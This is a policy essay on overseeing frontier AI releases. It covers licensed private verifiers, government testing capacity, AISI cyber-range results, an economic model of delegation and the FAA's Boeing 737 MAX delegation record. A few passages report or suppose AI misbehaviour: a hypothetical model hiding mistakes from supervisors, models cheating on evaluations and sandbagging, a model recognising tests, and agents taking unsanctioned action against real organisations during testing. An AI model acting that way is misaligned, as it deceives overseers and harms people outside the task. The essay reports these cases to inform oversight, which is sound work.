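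OpenAI has four embedded assessors, including METR. Each covers an agreed set of subjects and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. A delay could matter if a report were due the week of a launch.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. The comparison fairly describes their access, but bank examiners work for a regulator that can give the bank orders, while the main power METR's staff have is publicity. A report that a company had released a model against METR's advice would embarrass the company in front of customers and legislators, and might later become evidence in a lawsuit.

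A licence would give assessors a legal right to the information they need. Under the July bill, the government would also receive each report at the same time as the developer, so the developer could not ask for changes first. ARI complained in its letter that voluntary commitments to transparency "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The same limit will apply to the external auditors that six companies have promised to hire by 31 December. But the July bill has no rule against replacing a strict verifier with a more agreeable one, so a law alone would not solve this problem.

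### Why not simply fund CAISI?

One objection to private verifiers is that the government could spend the money on its own testers instead. The Washington Examiner piece answers that "the tests don't exist yet". If CAISI developed a single set of tests and they were poor, every developer would pass poor tests. If five verifiers used different methods, one would be more likely to notice something the others missed, and the rest could then copy its method.

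Like an industry body, verifiers could pay staff more than a government agency can, and they would follow a developer all year instead of seeing a model only for a few weeks before its release. The government would still control licensing and could halt a model, so it would not need to match the developer's expertise in everything. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his proposal, praised the July bill as the most complete federal framework so far for outside verification. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes AI auditing, had reservations about the June draft but called the July bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. A senior OpenAI executive has also endorsed compulsory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

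Several teams should be inventing the tests that are still missing, but this does not require private verifiers. CAISI could pay several teams and then run the best tests itself. The case for verifiers is stronger if Congress will not pay for a large public testing office, or if the number of frontier developers grows well beyond the current handful.

### Competition on leniency

The Foundation for American Innovation expects competition to keep verifiers good, because no developer wants one known for being slow, incompetent or expensive. But developers may also dislike a verifier that finds too many faults. The foundation argues more persuasively that a verifier could lose its licence for biased or shoddy work.

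Suppose a verifier earns $100 million a year, $20 million of it from Tern Labs. It believes a harsh report on Tern 4 would carry a 30% chance of losing Tern Labs' business, an expected loss of $6 million. If it writes a lenient report and the government finds out, it could lose the whole $100 million. Counting only one year's income, the lenient report is more profitable whenever the chance of discovery is below 6%.

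Waiting for disasters would be a poor way to find out which verifiers are too lenient. If a careless verifier left a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, it would still have about a 90% chance of going ten years without one. Its record would then look as good as a careful rival's, and it might have more clients because it was easier to work with.

The July bill partly addresses this by letting the under secretary order another assessment at any time to reproduce a verifier's findings. If such checks raised the chance of discovery to 20%, the lenient report in the example would cost the verifier an expected $20 million, making an honest report more profitable. The under secretary must also revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards. This requirement doesn't apply if the verifier had reported the problem, recommended an adequate fix and been ignored,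 so verifiers have a good reason to put problems in writing.

Revoking a verifier's licence may be hard. If three verifiers served five developers and one verifier lost its licence, the other two would have to take on its clients at once. Officials might tolerate mediocre work to avoid that. The bill also makes verifiers immune from lawsuits by people harmed in a catastrophe, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Some immunity is probably necessary, since no small nonprofit could insure itself against a $500 billion loss, but it leaves a careless verifier with little to lose except its licence.

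The July bill forbids developers to tie the yearly compliance auditor's pay to its findings, but does not expressly extend this ban to the more powerful licensed verifier. The under secretary could close this gap through the conflict-of-interest rules that the bill requires. A more thorough remedy would be for an agency to assign verifiers and pay them from a common fund. Experiments with pollution auditors suggest that this can make reports more honest. Assigning verifiers would give up some of the competition that Hadfield and Clark wanted, but verifiers could still compete for licences and for a larger share of the assignments, and the government, rather than developers, would judge their work.

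### A small pool of experts

The July bill seems written to allow for a shortage of verifiers. Developers would not have to hire one until a year after the under secretary licensed the first verifier with room for a client. If Congress passed the bill on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due at the end of June. Even if the first licence came that day, a developer could wait until mid-2028 to hire its verifier, and the first report might not arrive until the end of that year. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether there were enough verifiers and how independent they were.

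A small verifier could cover several dangers by hiring specialist subcontractors, such as a laboratory that studies biological weapons, while remaining responsible for the whole assessment. But subcontracting would not increase the number of people who understand how frontier models are trained, most of whom work for the companies that need checking.

METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, which shows how small the field is. This overlap helps because an evaluator who has seen two companies' safeguards can tell when one is falling behind. But if METR misjudged a new danger, both companies might get the same bad advice, which would defeat the purpose of having several verifiers with different methods.

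Evaluators and developers also tend to know each other. A verifier's employee who worked at Tern Labs two years ago and hopes to return might give a former colleague the benefit of the doubt without being bribed. The July bill requires verifiers to disclose their funding, examine their own staff for conflicts and show that they are independent of the AI industry. It leaves the details to the under secretary, including whether an employee could join Tern Labs the month after assessing it.

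A waiting period of a year or two before such moves would be sensible. A ban on hiring anyone who had worked for a developer would probably do more harm than good, because it would exclude many of the people best able to spot a misleading test result.

### Classified tests

A private verifier without security clearance could not use the NSA's classified cyber benchmark. It might find that Tern 4 could not break into any network it tried, while government testers knew of a weakness in hospital systems that Tern 4 could exploit in minutes. The July bill entitles verifiers to see the developer's unredacted records but not the government's.

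Giving some of the verifiers' staff security clearances would help, and private contractors already do much secret work for the US government. But requiring clearances would shrink the pool of experts further, since many AI researchers are foreign nationals, who generally cannot get them. The alternative is to leave the secret tests to officials. Ball says his system might encourage safeguards such as giving models to the government for national security tests before deployment. The verifier would then judge the developer's other precautions, and someone in government would have to combine the two sets of findings before the launch. MONITOR's approval requirement would create a step at which to do this, but the July FRONTIER Act would not.

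## How far developers know more than regulators, and when that justifies delegation

A developer usually has more skilled staff than its regulator, more computing power, freer access to the model and fuller knowledge of how it trained the model. Together these advantages make up the expertise gap. A government can hire staff and buy computing power, but it needs the developer's agreement or a law to get access to the model and the developer's private records. Even then, some questions about a frontier model would remain unanswered, because the developer doesn't know the answers either.

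These differences matter because people often cite the whole gap between what developers and regulators know as a reason to let developers decide. If $100 million a year would close part of that gap, Congress could spend the money instead of delegating on that basis.

### Staff and money

CAISI's budget of about $15 million is small for its job. According to a May 2026 cost estimate by the think tank IFP, up to $10 million of it came from Congress for fiscal year 2026, and the rest was one year's share of a loan from a federal technology fund. The Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), carried by ABC News, counted only the $10 million and put it at about an eighth of the budget of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which implies that AISI has roughly $80 million a year.

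IFP estimated that CAISI would need $26 million a year to run basic evaluations and $84 million to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan. The president requested $27 million for CAISI in the 2027 budget, but officials prepared that request before Anthropic released Mythos Preview. If the United States spent the same share of its government budget on testing AI as the UK does, CAISI would get $850 million.

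More funding has support in both parties. Sexton notes that the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, has called for at least $100 million a year. Its *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* warned that the government risked falling too far behind the private sector to fulfill its role, and made hiring AI experts a priority. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte that would write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

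Pay is harder to fix than the total budget. IFP's estimate is based on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, and a full cost of about $350,000 per person. Thomas's figure for a good AI engineer, about $1 million a year, is nearly three times that cost. At $350,000 each, a $10 million appropriation would pay for at most 28 people and leave nothing for computing, while AISI had more than 30 researchers on its technical team in May 2024. CAISI's parent agency can pay some senior scientists above the normal limit, so Congress could narrow the pay gap without creating a new kind of body.

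A higher salary may not be enough if the job is unstable. In April 2026 the government hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months. By November the head of CAISI's parent agency was also its acting director, and CAISI had stopped publishing its evaluations. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had also begun asking CAISI staff to report to it informally. Some observers thought this could bring CAISI more attention and money, while others feared political pressure on its findings. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most proposals still use the old name.

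Governments can also contract for expertise. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported in October that Scale AI had published DualChem, a test meant to help agencies judge the risk of using AI models in chemistry. For the longer term, Nguyen and colleagues suggest paying for students' training in return for a period of public service, as the intelligence agencies do. They also want conflict-of-interest rules that make evaluation a career of its own rather than a step toward a job at a developer.

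Even with these limits, both governments test models regularly. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and AISI reported testing more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years of research. One total is of evaluations and the other is of systems, so they do not show which office does more.

### Computing power

A regulator needs much less computing power than a developer because it tests models rather than training them. In its $84 million budget, IFP set computing at about 8% of staff and overhead costs, or less than $6 million a year.

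That sum assumes that the model stays on the developer's computers or on ordinary rented ones. A government that wanted to keep unreleased models on its own computers would need much better security, since a single office holding every developer's newest model would be an obvious target for spies. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposed an enlarged CAISI with dedicated high-security computing. It estimated that the centre would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run, which is still small compared with what developers spend.

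Saving money on computing can distort the results, however. Testers normally limit how much computing a model may use on each task, and AISI found that raising the limit changes how capable a model appears. If the agency stopped each attempt by Tern 4 after an hour and a criminal let it run for two days, the agency might clear the model even though it could do what the test was meant to rule out.

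### Access to the model

Nguyen and colleagues point out that each developer today decides what access to give, under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time. A larger budget for CAISI would not change that.

To evaluate Tern 4, officials also need a version that rarely refuses requests, like the one OpenAI's staff test, and only Tern Labs can supply it. If they could use the model only as customers do, they would learn little about what it could do for someone who got past its safeguards or stole the weights. The European Commission already has legal powers to evaluate a model itself, but CAISI and AISI depend on the developers' consent.

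Once a model's weights are public, evaluators can test it without the developer's permission. AISI found in the summer of 2026 that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A government without access to closed models could therefore study similar abilities about half a year after those models came out. That would help it prepare defences, but it would be too late to inform the decision to release the closed models.

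### Knowledge of the training

The hardest part of the knowledge gap to measure is what the developer learned while making the model. Suppose an early version of Tern 4 hid a mistake from the people supervising it, and Tern Labs trained it until the behavior no longer appeared. The finished model then passes every honesty test. An outside tester sees only a good score. Tern Labs' staff know about the earlier problem and have some idea whether the extra training removed it or taught the model to hide mistakes better.

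A tester who finds that a model lacks a dangerous ability also needs to know why it lacks it. AISI tested removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models, which biologists use to study and design proteins. The method worked, but its effects would not necessarily survive fine-tuning, meaning further training by somebody else.

A law could require Tern Labs to keep its training records, hand them over and make its staff available for interviews. Officials would still need to know what to ask for, and staff might have been too busy to write down the most useful observation. Embedded assessors should have a better chance of hearing about it. The developer will probably still know more than officials do under any law.

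### Zero Energy

AISI's test of OpenAI's models, published on 1 December 2026, is the best evidence so far that a government body can evaluate the strongest models. The institute uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier range, a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended company network. AISI reported that it succeeded in three of ten attempts.

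AISI then spent five months on a harder range called Zero Energy. It built the range with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Earlier ranges contained a weakness for the model to find. AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes Zero Energy as an enterprise network with no intentionally planted way in.

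GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, and its fastest run took just over five hours and about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

AISI got these results after switching off the models' cyber safeguards. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the results do not show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company. But they do show what might happen if the safeguards failed, which someone deciding on a release would want to know.

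The institute could do this only because OpenAI cooperated. The institute's staff tested an unreleased copy of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, and the results became public about two weeks after the launch. Four days were enough for the runs, so a similar review need not delay a release much if the range is ready. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the institute expects to test other developers' models in future, for which it will need their cooperation too.

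AISI, a government body, concluded that its results supported OpenAI's view that both models had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out that level, so an independent test was useful even to the company that knew the most about the model.

AISI had expected the Zero Energy range to stay difficult for much longer, but two models now succeed at it every time, so AISI cannot use it to tell whether the next one is more dangerous. A government that wants to keep up has to pay for the next range before it knows how good the next model will be.

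### What nobody knows yet

Irregular, a private evaluator, got a less alarming result with different targets. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test on real software and hardware in which the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the "Elite" class. The two findings are compatible, since a company network can have weaknesses that its individual products do not. GPT-6 Astra did better on Irregular's hard challenges (39%) than on the medium ones (30%), so Irregular could not reliably predict what the model would find difficult.

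Tern 4's four failures in 200 attempts leave some doubt, and so does a perfect score, because 12 successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate of about 78%.

Models can also make test results misleading by cheating or by performing below their ability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a high score may mean that the model found a shortcut. In December 2025, AISI compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

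A model might also behave better when it recognises a test. AISI put an AI agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent still worked out the institute's name, the identity of one of the human operators and a timeline of some of the institute's research. This doesn't show that the agent changed its behaviour, only that it had enough information to do so.

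Testing can be dangerous. During a routine cyber evaluation at AISI, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they depend on. OpenAI also failed to isolate its own tests, so neither a public nor a private tester has solved this problem.

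Developers have no advantage over regulators when a test misleads both. If Tern 4 detects that it is being tested and behaves well because of it, Tern Labs and the agency will both get the wrong answer. Delegation would then give the company the decision without adding any knowledge, and the company would still profit from deciding that its tests were good enough.

### The theory of delegation

Economists have studied a general version of this problem, in which the person in charge knows less than an expert who wants something slightly different. In *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984), Bengt Holmström asked which choices the person in charge should leave to the expert. The person in charge controls only which options are permitted, and the expert chooses freely among them.

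A regulator can instead ask the developer for advice and keep the decision. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) why this works poorly if nobody can check the advice. An official who knows that Tern Labs always recommends a slightly wider release will discount its recommendation. Tern Labs will expect that and exaggerate. In the end it can communicate only in broad categories, which become less informative as its interests diverge further from the official's.

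*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares delegating a decision to an expert with keeping the decision and asking the expert for advice. Delegation usually works better if the expert's interests are fairly close to those of the person in charge, because the expert can then use everything they know to make the decision. *Optimal Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows which limits to place on the expert, and when a single cap is best.

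### A worked example

On a hypothetical scale of how openly to release a model, 0 means a few vetted customers get it and 1 means anyone can buy it with light safeguards. The right level for Tern 4 is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Tern Labs knows the right level, but the government does not. Tern Labs prefers a release that is more open than the right level by *b*, which may take it past 1, for instance to publishing the weights. The loss from a decision is the square of its distance from the right level, so an error of 0.2 causes four times the loss of an error of 0.1.

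A government that decides without any information does best to choose 0.5, which gives an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. If it delegates the decision completely, Tern Labs always overshoots by *b* and the loss is *b*². Full delegation is therefore better only if *b* is below the square root of 1/12, or about 0.289.

The government can improve on this by setting a cap at 1 − *b*. If *b* is 0.3, Tern Labs can choose any level up to 0.7. When the right level is below 0.4, the company still overshoots by 0.3. When the right level is above 0.4, the company chooses 0.7, which is too open for models whose right level is below 0.7 and too restrictive for those whose right level is above it. The average loss is *b*² − 4*b*³/3. At *b* = 0.3 that is 0.054, compared with 0.090 without the cap.

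The table gives the average loss for four values of *b*. The advice column assumes the most informative communication that Crawford and Sobel's theory allows.

| Developer's lean towards release (*b*) | Government decides alone | Government takes advice | Full delegation | Delegation with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
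| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |

A cap adds little when the developer's lean is small. At a lean of 0.3, the developer's advice is worthless and full delegation is worse than guessing, but delegation with a cap still works fairly well. At 0.5, capped delegation is no better than the government deciding alone.

The cap means that the government keeps the decision on the riskiest kinds of release. Tern Labs could decide to sell Tern 4 through its own servers with strong safeguards, but it would need official permission to remove most of those safeguards or publish the weights. (On a scale of caution, which runs the other way, the cap is a minimum of 0.3.) In the example, the government never allows a release above the cap. A real government could test such models and approve some of them, which should reduce the loss further if its tests are at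 all reliable.

The cap has one serious weakness. If the right level for Tern 4 is 0, because the model is too dangerous for anyone but a few vetted customers, Tern Labs will still release it at 0.3, which the cap allows. The government also needs a lower cap for models that show dangerous abilities, and it can set one only if somebody it trusts tests for those abilities.

Even a crude test that showed only whether the right level was above or below 0.5 would help a great deal. The agency would choose 0.25 or 0.75, and its average loss would fall from 0.083 to 0.021. That is less than half the loss from capped delegation to a developer that knows the exact answer but has a lean of 0.3. Zero Energy separated OpenAI's models at least as cleanly, since one always failed and two always succeeded, but it measured a single ability and not how openly OpenAI should release the models. With the crude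 test, full delegation would be better than the agency's own decision only if *b* were below 0.144. Building public expertise therefore weakens the case for delegation, even if the developer still knows far more.

### Where the example misleads

Under squared error, a release that is too open is as bad as one that is equally too cautious. This is plainly wrong for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. If being too open were ten times as bad, an uninformed government would choose 0.24 instead of 0.5, and full delegation would be better than that choice only if *b* were below 0.139. The factor of ten is arbitrary, and it could be far too low for some disasters.

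The example also assumes that the developer knows the right answer. OpenAI was unsure about Astra's cyber abilities until it tested the model further, and all developers face the problems with testing described above. Suppose Tern Labs' own estimate is typically wrong by about 0.17. The government bears that error as well as the company's lean, so the limit for full delegation falls from 0.289 to about 0.231.

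The government also cannot observe *b*. If officials thought it was 0.1 when it was really 0.3, they would set the cap at 0.9 and lose 0.063 on average, compared with 0.054 under the right cap. They would still do better than deciding without information, so a rough estimate would be good enough in this example. A bigger difficulty is that *b* can change. A company that was careful in January might lean much further towards release in March, after a rival's launch or before it sells shares to the public.

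### Measuring the lean

Nobody has a good estimate of *b* for any AI developer. OpenAI rated its own models as Critical, and AISI's tests supported that rating. This is some evidence that OpenAI reports dangerous abilities honestly, although a high rating may also impress customers. But a company can be honest about what its model can do and still be too optimistic about its safeguards.

Better evidence would come from giving a developer's full file on a model to reviewers who have no stake in the release and don't know what the developer decided. The reviewers would say how openly they would release the model. The average amount by which the developer's choices were more open than theirs, across releases, would be an estimate of *b*. If the differences typically varied by 0.3 from one release to another, it would take about 35 releases to estimate *b* to within 0.1, which might mean two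 years of releases from all the leading developers combined.

Researchers could also compare a developer's release decisions with and without a rival about to launch. If safeguards were weaker or testing was shorter when a rival was close, that would suggest that the developer's bias toward release grows under competitive pressure. Developers could publish, before each release, how likely they think a serious incident is. After enough releases, outsiders could check whether those estimates had been too optimistic.

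All of this depends on evidence the developer did not select. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that AI safety claims still rely entirely on tests that companies produce or on outside assessors they choose. AISI's work shows that "entirely" is too strong, but the complaint is mostly right. A government could re-test a random sample of models and compare its results with the developer's. Experiments in other industries that changed who chose and paid the auditor have measured bias this way. Since CAISI stopped publishing its evaluations, outsiders have had few American government results to compare with a developer's.

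## Aviation: manufacturers that certify their own aircraft

Some Boeing employees approve parts of Boeing's own aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator. The FAA delegates some of its approval authority to manufacturers, with conditions, through a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). ODA is the closest working example of delegated release authority. The FAA has taken back some of the authority it gave Boeing.

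### How a manufacturer gets the authority

A new airliner needs two main approvals. A type certificate approves a design, such as the 737 MAX 8. An airworthiness certificate confirms that a particular aircraft matches an approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA is responsible for both, but a federal statute, 49 USC 44702(d), lets it delegate matters related to issuing a certificate to a "qualified private person". These matters include the examinations, tests and inspections done before a certificate is issued, according to the FAA's *Delegated Organizations*.

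The FAA had delegated work to individuals and companies for decades before 2005. Its *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) replaced the older schemes for companies, made more companies eligible and let them do more.

To apply, a company describes its qualifications and the powers it wants, including their limits. The FAA's *Become an ODA* says that not every qualified company will get one. The agency considers how much work the company generates, how the FAA would benefit, and whether it has enough staff to supervise the arrangement. FAA guidance calls the authority "a privilege, not a right", and the agency can suspend or end it.

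An approved company sets up a unit of at least two people, who stay on the company's payroll but represent the FAA when they make a finding. If a manufacturer redesigns the latch on a cargo door, for example, it drafts a certification plan that lists the FAA's existing safety rules for latches and the tests or calculations that will show compliance. Its engineers run the tests. A member of the unit (a designee) then compares the results with the rules and signs a statement of compliance in the FAA's name. The FAA can rely on that signature when it approves the changed design.

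The FAA writes the standards and issues the type certificate. It also makes the decisions that existing rules do not settle. Designees may not approve unproven technology, grant exemptions, or write the special conditions that apply when an aircraft has an unusual feature. For everything else, the FAA decides project by project which findings to delegate, and it can step in at any point. At the time of the 737 MAX crashes, a team of FAA specialists supervised each company's unit and audited it in detail every two years.

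### Why the FAA delegates, and the record before 2018

Around 2020 the FAA relied on about 7,500 designees, while its own aircraft certification service had about 1,340 staff. For several decades it has routinely delegated more than 90% of the certification work on airliner projects, according to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce*. Without designees, the FAA would need a far larger staff or manufacturers would wait much longer for certification. The agency also admits that it cannot keep up with new technology alone, while company engineers work with it every day.

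Most other countries' aviation authorities delegate too, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA convened this review after the MAX crashes, with members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities. Its chair, Christopher Hart, described the safety record as exemplary. Over five years, airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and US airlines had had one passenger death in more than ten years.

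The American part of that record shows that flying can be very safe under extensive delegation, but not how much delegation contributed, because pilot training, maintenance and accident investigations also make flying safer. Crash statistics would also be slow to reveal a decline in certification quality, since an airliner design can take five years to certify and then fly for decades.

### The 737 MAX

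Boeing applied in 2012 to have the MAX approved as a new version of the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. The company was under heavy pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. The MAX had larger engines, which changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

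The FAA initially let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the project's certification plans, and it delegated more as the work went on. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that this practice did not appear to be widespread at the FAA. A designee who accepts a plan helps decide what evidence the company must produce, and colleagues in the same unit may then judge that evidence. The FAA at first kept the MCAS-related safety documents for its own review, but later delegated those too.

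Boeing had designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, but test flights showed that the MAX also behaved unacceptably when close to a stall at low speed. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power over the horizontal stabiliser, the movable surface on the tail that tilts the nose up or down. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove references to MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and the FAA agreed.

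The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign until after the first crash, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The staff could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign with the request.

The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020) compiled a timeline of the 737 Max's certification and found that Boeing had not sent the FAA documents detailing the redesign. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) reported that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change but key certification engineers did not. Some of the final flight tests in late 2016 still used the older, weaker version of MCAS, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to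 FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*.

The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta triggered MCAS, which pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane hit the sea. All 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019 another bad sensor reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died, bringing the total to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later.

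### Which faults came from delegation

In 2021 the DOT Office of Inspector General concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. This makes the case more worrying, because better compliance would not have prevented the crashes.

Some of the failures did come from delegation. The House committee documented four instances in which Boeing's designees failed to represent the FAA's interests:

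- In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic". Four designees knew of this evidence. The committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA.
- In 2013 a designee agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. Boeing's minutes warned that calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact".
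- In 2016 a designee raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor readings, but did not take them to the FAA. Both problems contributed to the crashes.
- A designee knew in 2017 and 2018 that Boeing was delivering aircraft on which a warning of disagreement between the two sensors did not work, and did not inform the FAA.

The committee accepted that some of these failures to inform the FAA broke no rule. A person acting for the FAA could therefore withhold information it badly needed and still comply with its requirements.

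Designees also had reasons to keep quiet. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing's procedures also discouraged direct contact with the FAA. Designees first had to try to resolve difficult questions within the unit. They could contact the FAA only about technical matters, and then had to send the unit a summary of the conversation.

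The FAA already knew about the conflict of interest. Its 2015 settlement with Boeing, which resolved 13 enforcement investigations into production and safety problems, barred the two most senior people in the unit from advocating for the company. Boeing initially paid $12 million, a small sum for a company of its size.

The FAA also had few staff to supervise Boeing. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. Those engineers had to audit Boeing's unit as well as review the work the FAA had not delegated, and the office could assign only two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme. The Joint Authorities Technical Review did not consider extensive delegation unsafe in itself, provided the FAA stayed closely involved. But it believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design.

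Other failures concerned disclosure and could have misled government reviewers just as easily. Boeing mentioned MCAS to the FAA in 2012 and 2013 but concentrated on the larger engines and other changes, according to Insurance Journal's *Boeing Withheld Facts on Flight-Control System Blamed for 2 Fatal Crashes* (2020). Boeing's submissions spread the description of MCAS across several documents. The FAA received only a summary of the main hazard analysis, too late to influence the design. If FAA engineers had made every finding themselves from the same papers, they might still have approved the aircraft, though they might also have asked more questions than Boeing's designees did.

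The FAA made engineering and management mistakes of its own. In its guidance for test flights, it often assumed that a pilot would take one second to notice a malfunction and three more to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported those times, and research on airline pilots had found much longer ones. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees a second, or a little over one degree in four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could handle. In ten seconds, the redesigned version could move it more than twice as far.

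FAA rules also allowed Boeing to certify the MAX mostly by examining what had changed since the previous 737, without analysing how every change interacted with the rest of the aircraft. On the Boeing 787, FAA managers overruled their own specialists about lightning protection. Ending delegation would have fixed none of these problems and would have given those managers more decisions to make.

### The 2020 reform

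Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020. The table lists its main provisions and the problem each one addresses.

| Provision | What it requires | Problem in the MAX case |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Manufacturers must give the FAA safety-critical information, including about systems that act without a pilot's command, and keep it up to date | Boeing did not send documents detailing the 2016 redesign |
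| Limit on delegation | For critical design features, the FAA must check the assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates findings, except on routine tasks | The FAA delegated MCAS safety documents without understanding the system |
| Approval of designees | The FAA must approve new unit members at aircraft manufacturers | Boeing chose the people who represented the FAA |
| Ban on interference | Company supervisors may not obstruct or pressure designees | Designees reported undue pressure |
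| Safety management | Manufacturers must have a formal system for finding and reducing risks | Boeing did not act properly on internal warnings |
| Whistleblower protection | Manufacturers' employees gain protection when they report safety violations | Employees feared retaliation |
| Changed aircraft | The FAA must work towards assessing a change's effect on the whole aircraft | The review of the MAX was fragmented |
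| Crew alerts | New airliner designs need a modern system for alerting pilots to faults | The FAA had exempted the MAX, partly because of the cost |
| Expert panel | Outside experts must review the safety culture of manufacturers with delegated authority | The FAA had not resolved long-standing problems in Boeing's unit |

The limit on delegation is probably the most important provision. Manufacturers can still do most of the certification work, but the FAA has to examine how pilots are likely to respond to a system like MCAS before delegating work on it. The approval rule covers designees a company has selected since 1 January 2022, according to the U.S. Code's *Approval of organization designation authorization unit members*.

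Other provisions have proved harder to carry out. The inspector general still lists its recommendation to update the rule for changed aircraft as open. Congress's own requirement on crew alerts was due to apply from the end of 2022 and would have covered two versions of the MAX that the FAA had not yet certified. Congress exempted them just before the deadline, in return for other safety improvements.

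### Designees after the reform

Pressure on designees has continued. Boeing's 2019 survey of its designees found that 44% reported undue pressure and 37% feared retaliation. In a 2022 survey, 49% said that interference by managers had eased, 45% saw no change and 6% thought it had worsened, according to The Spokesman-Review. Whistleblowers also told the Senate Commerce Committee about undue pressure on engineers at several manufacturers, not only Boeing, and about understaffed FAA offices.

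The expert panel required by Congress published its findings on Boeing in February 2024. Boeing had by then reorganised its unit to shield designees from its managers, but those managers could still influence designees' salaries and furlough rankings, according to Forecast International's *ODA Review Panel Issues Report on Boeing’s Safety Culture* (2024). A designee who delayed a profitable aircraft could therefore still be penalised for it later, without anyone giving an improper order. The panel also found that Boeing gave pilots too little say in aircraft design, and that its safety procedures kept changing and confused employees (AVweb's *Report Raps Boeing Internal Safety Oversight*).

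The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing alone. The FAA accepted all of them, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

A month before the panel reported, a door plug blew out of the side of a 737 MAX 9 during an Alaska Airlines flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it in place, a fault in production rather than design. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) reported that in a Boeing survey that May, only 47% of respondents answered favourably when asked whether their team kept its standards despite schedule pressure. In October the DOT Office of Inspector General (2024) made 16 recommendations to improve the FAA's oversight of Boeing's production. The FAA was not using data to decide what to audit, according to AIN's *DOT IG* (2024).

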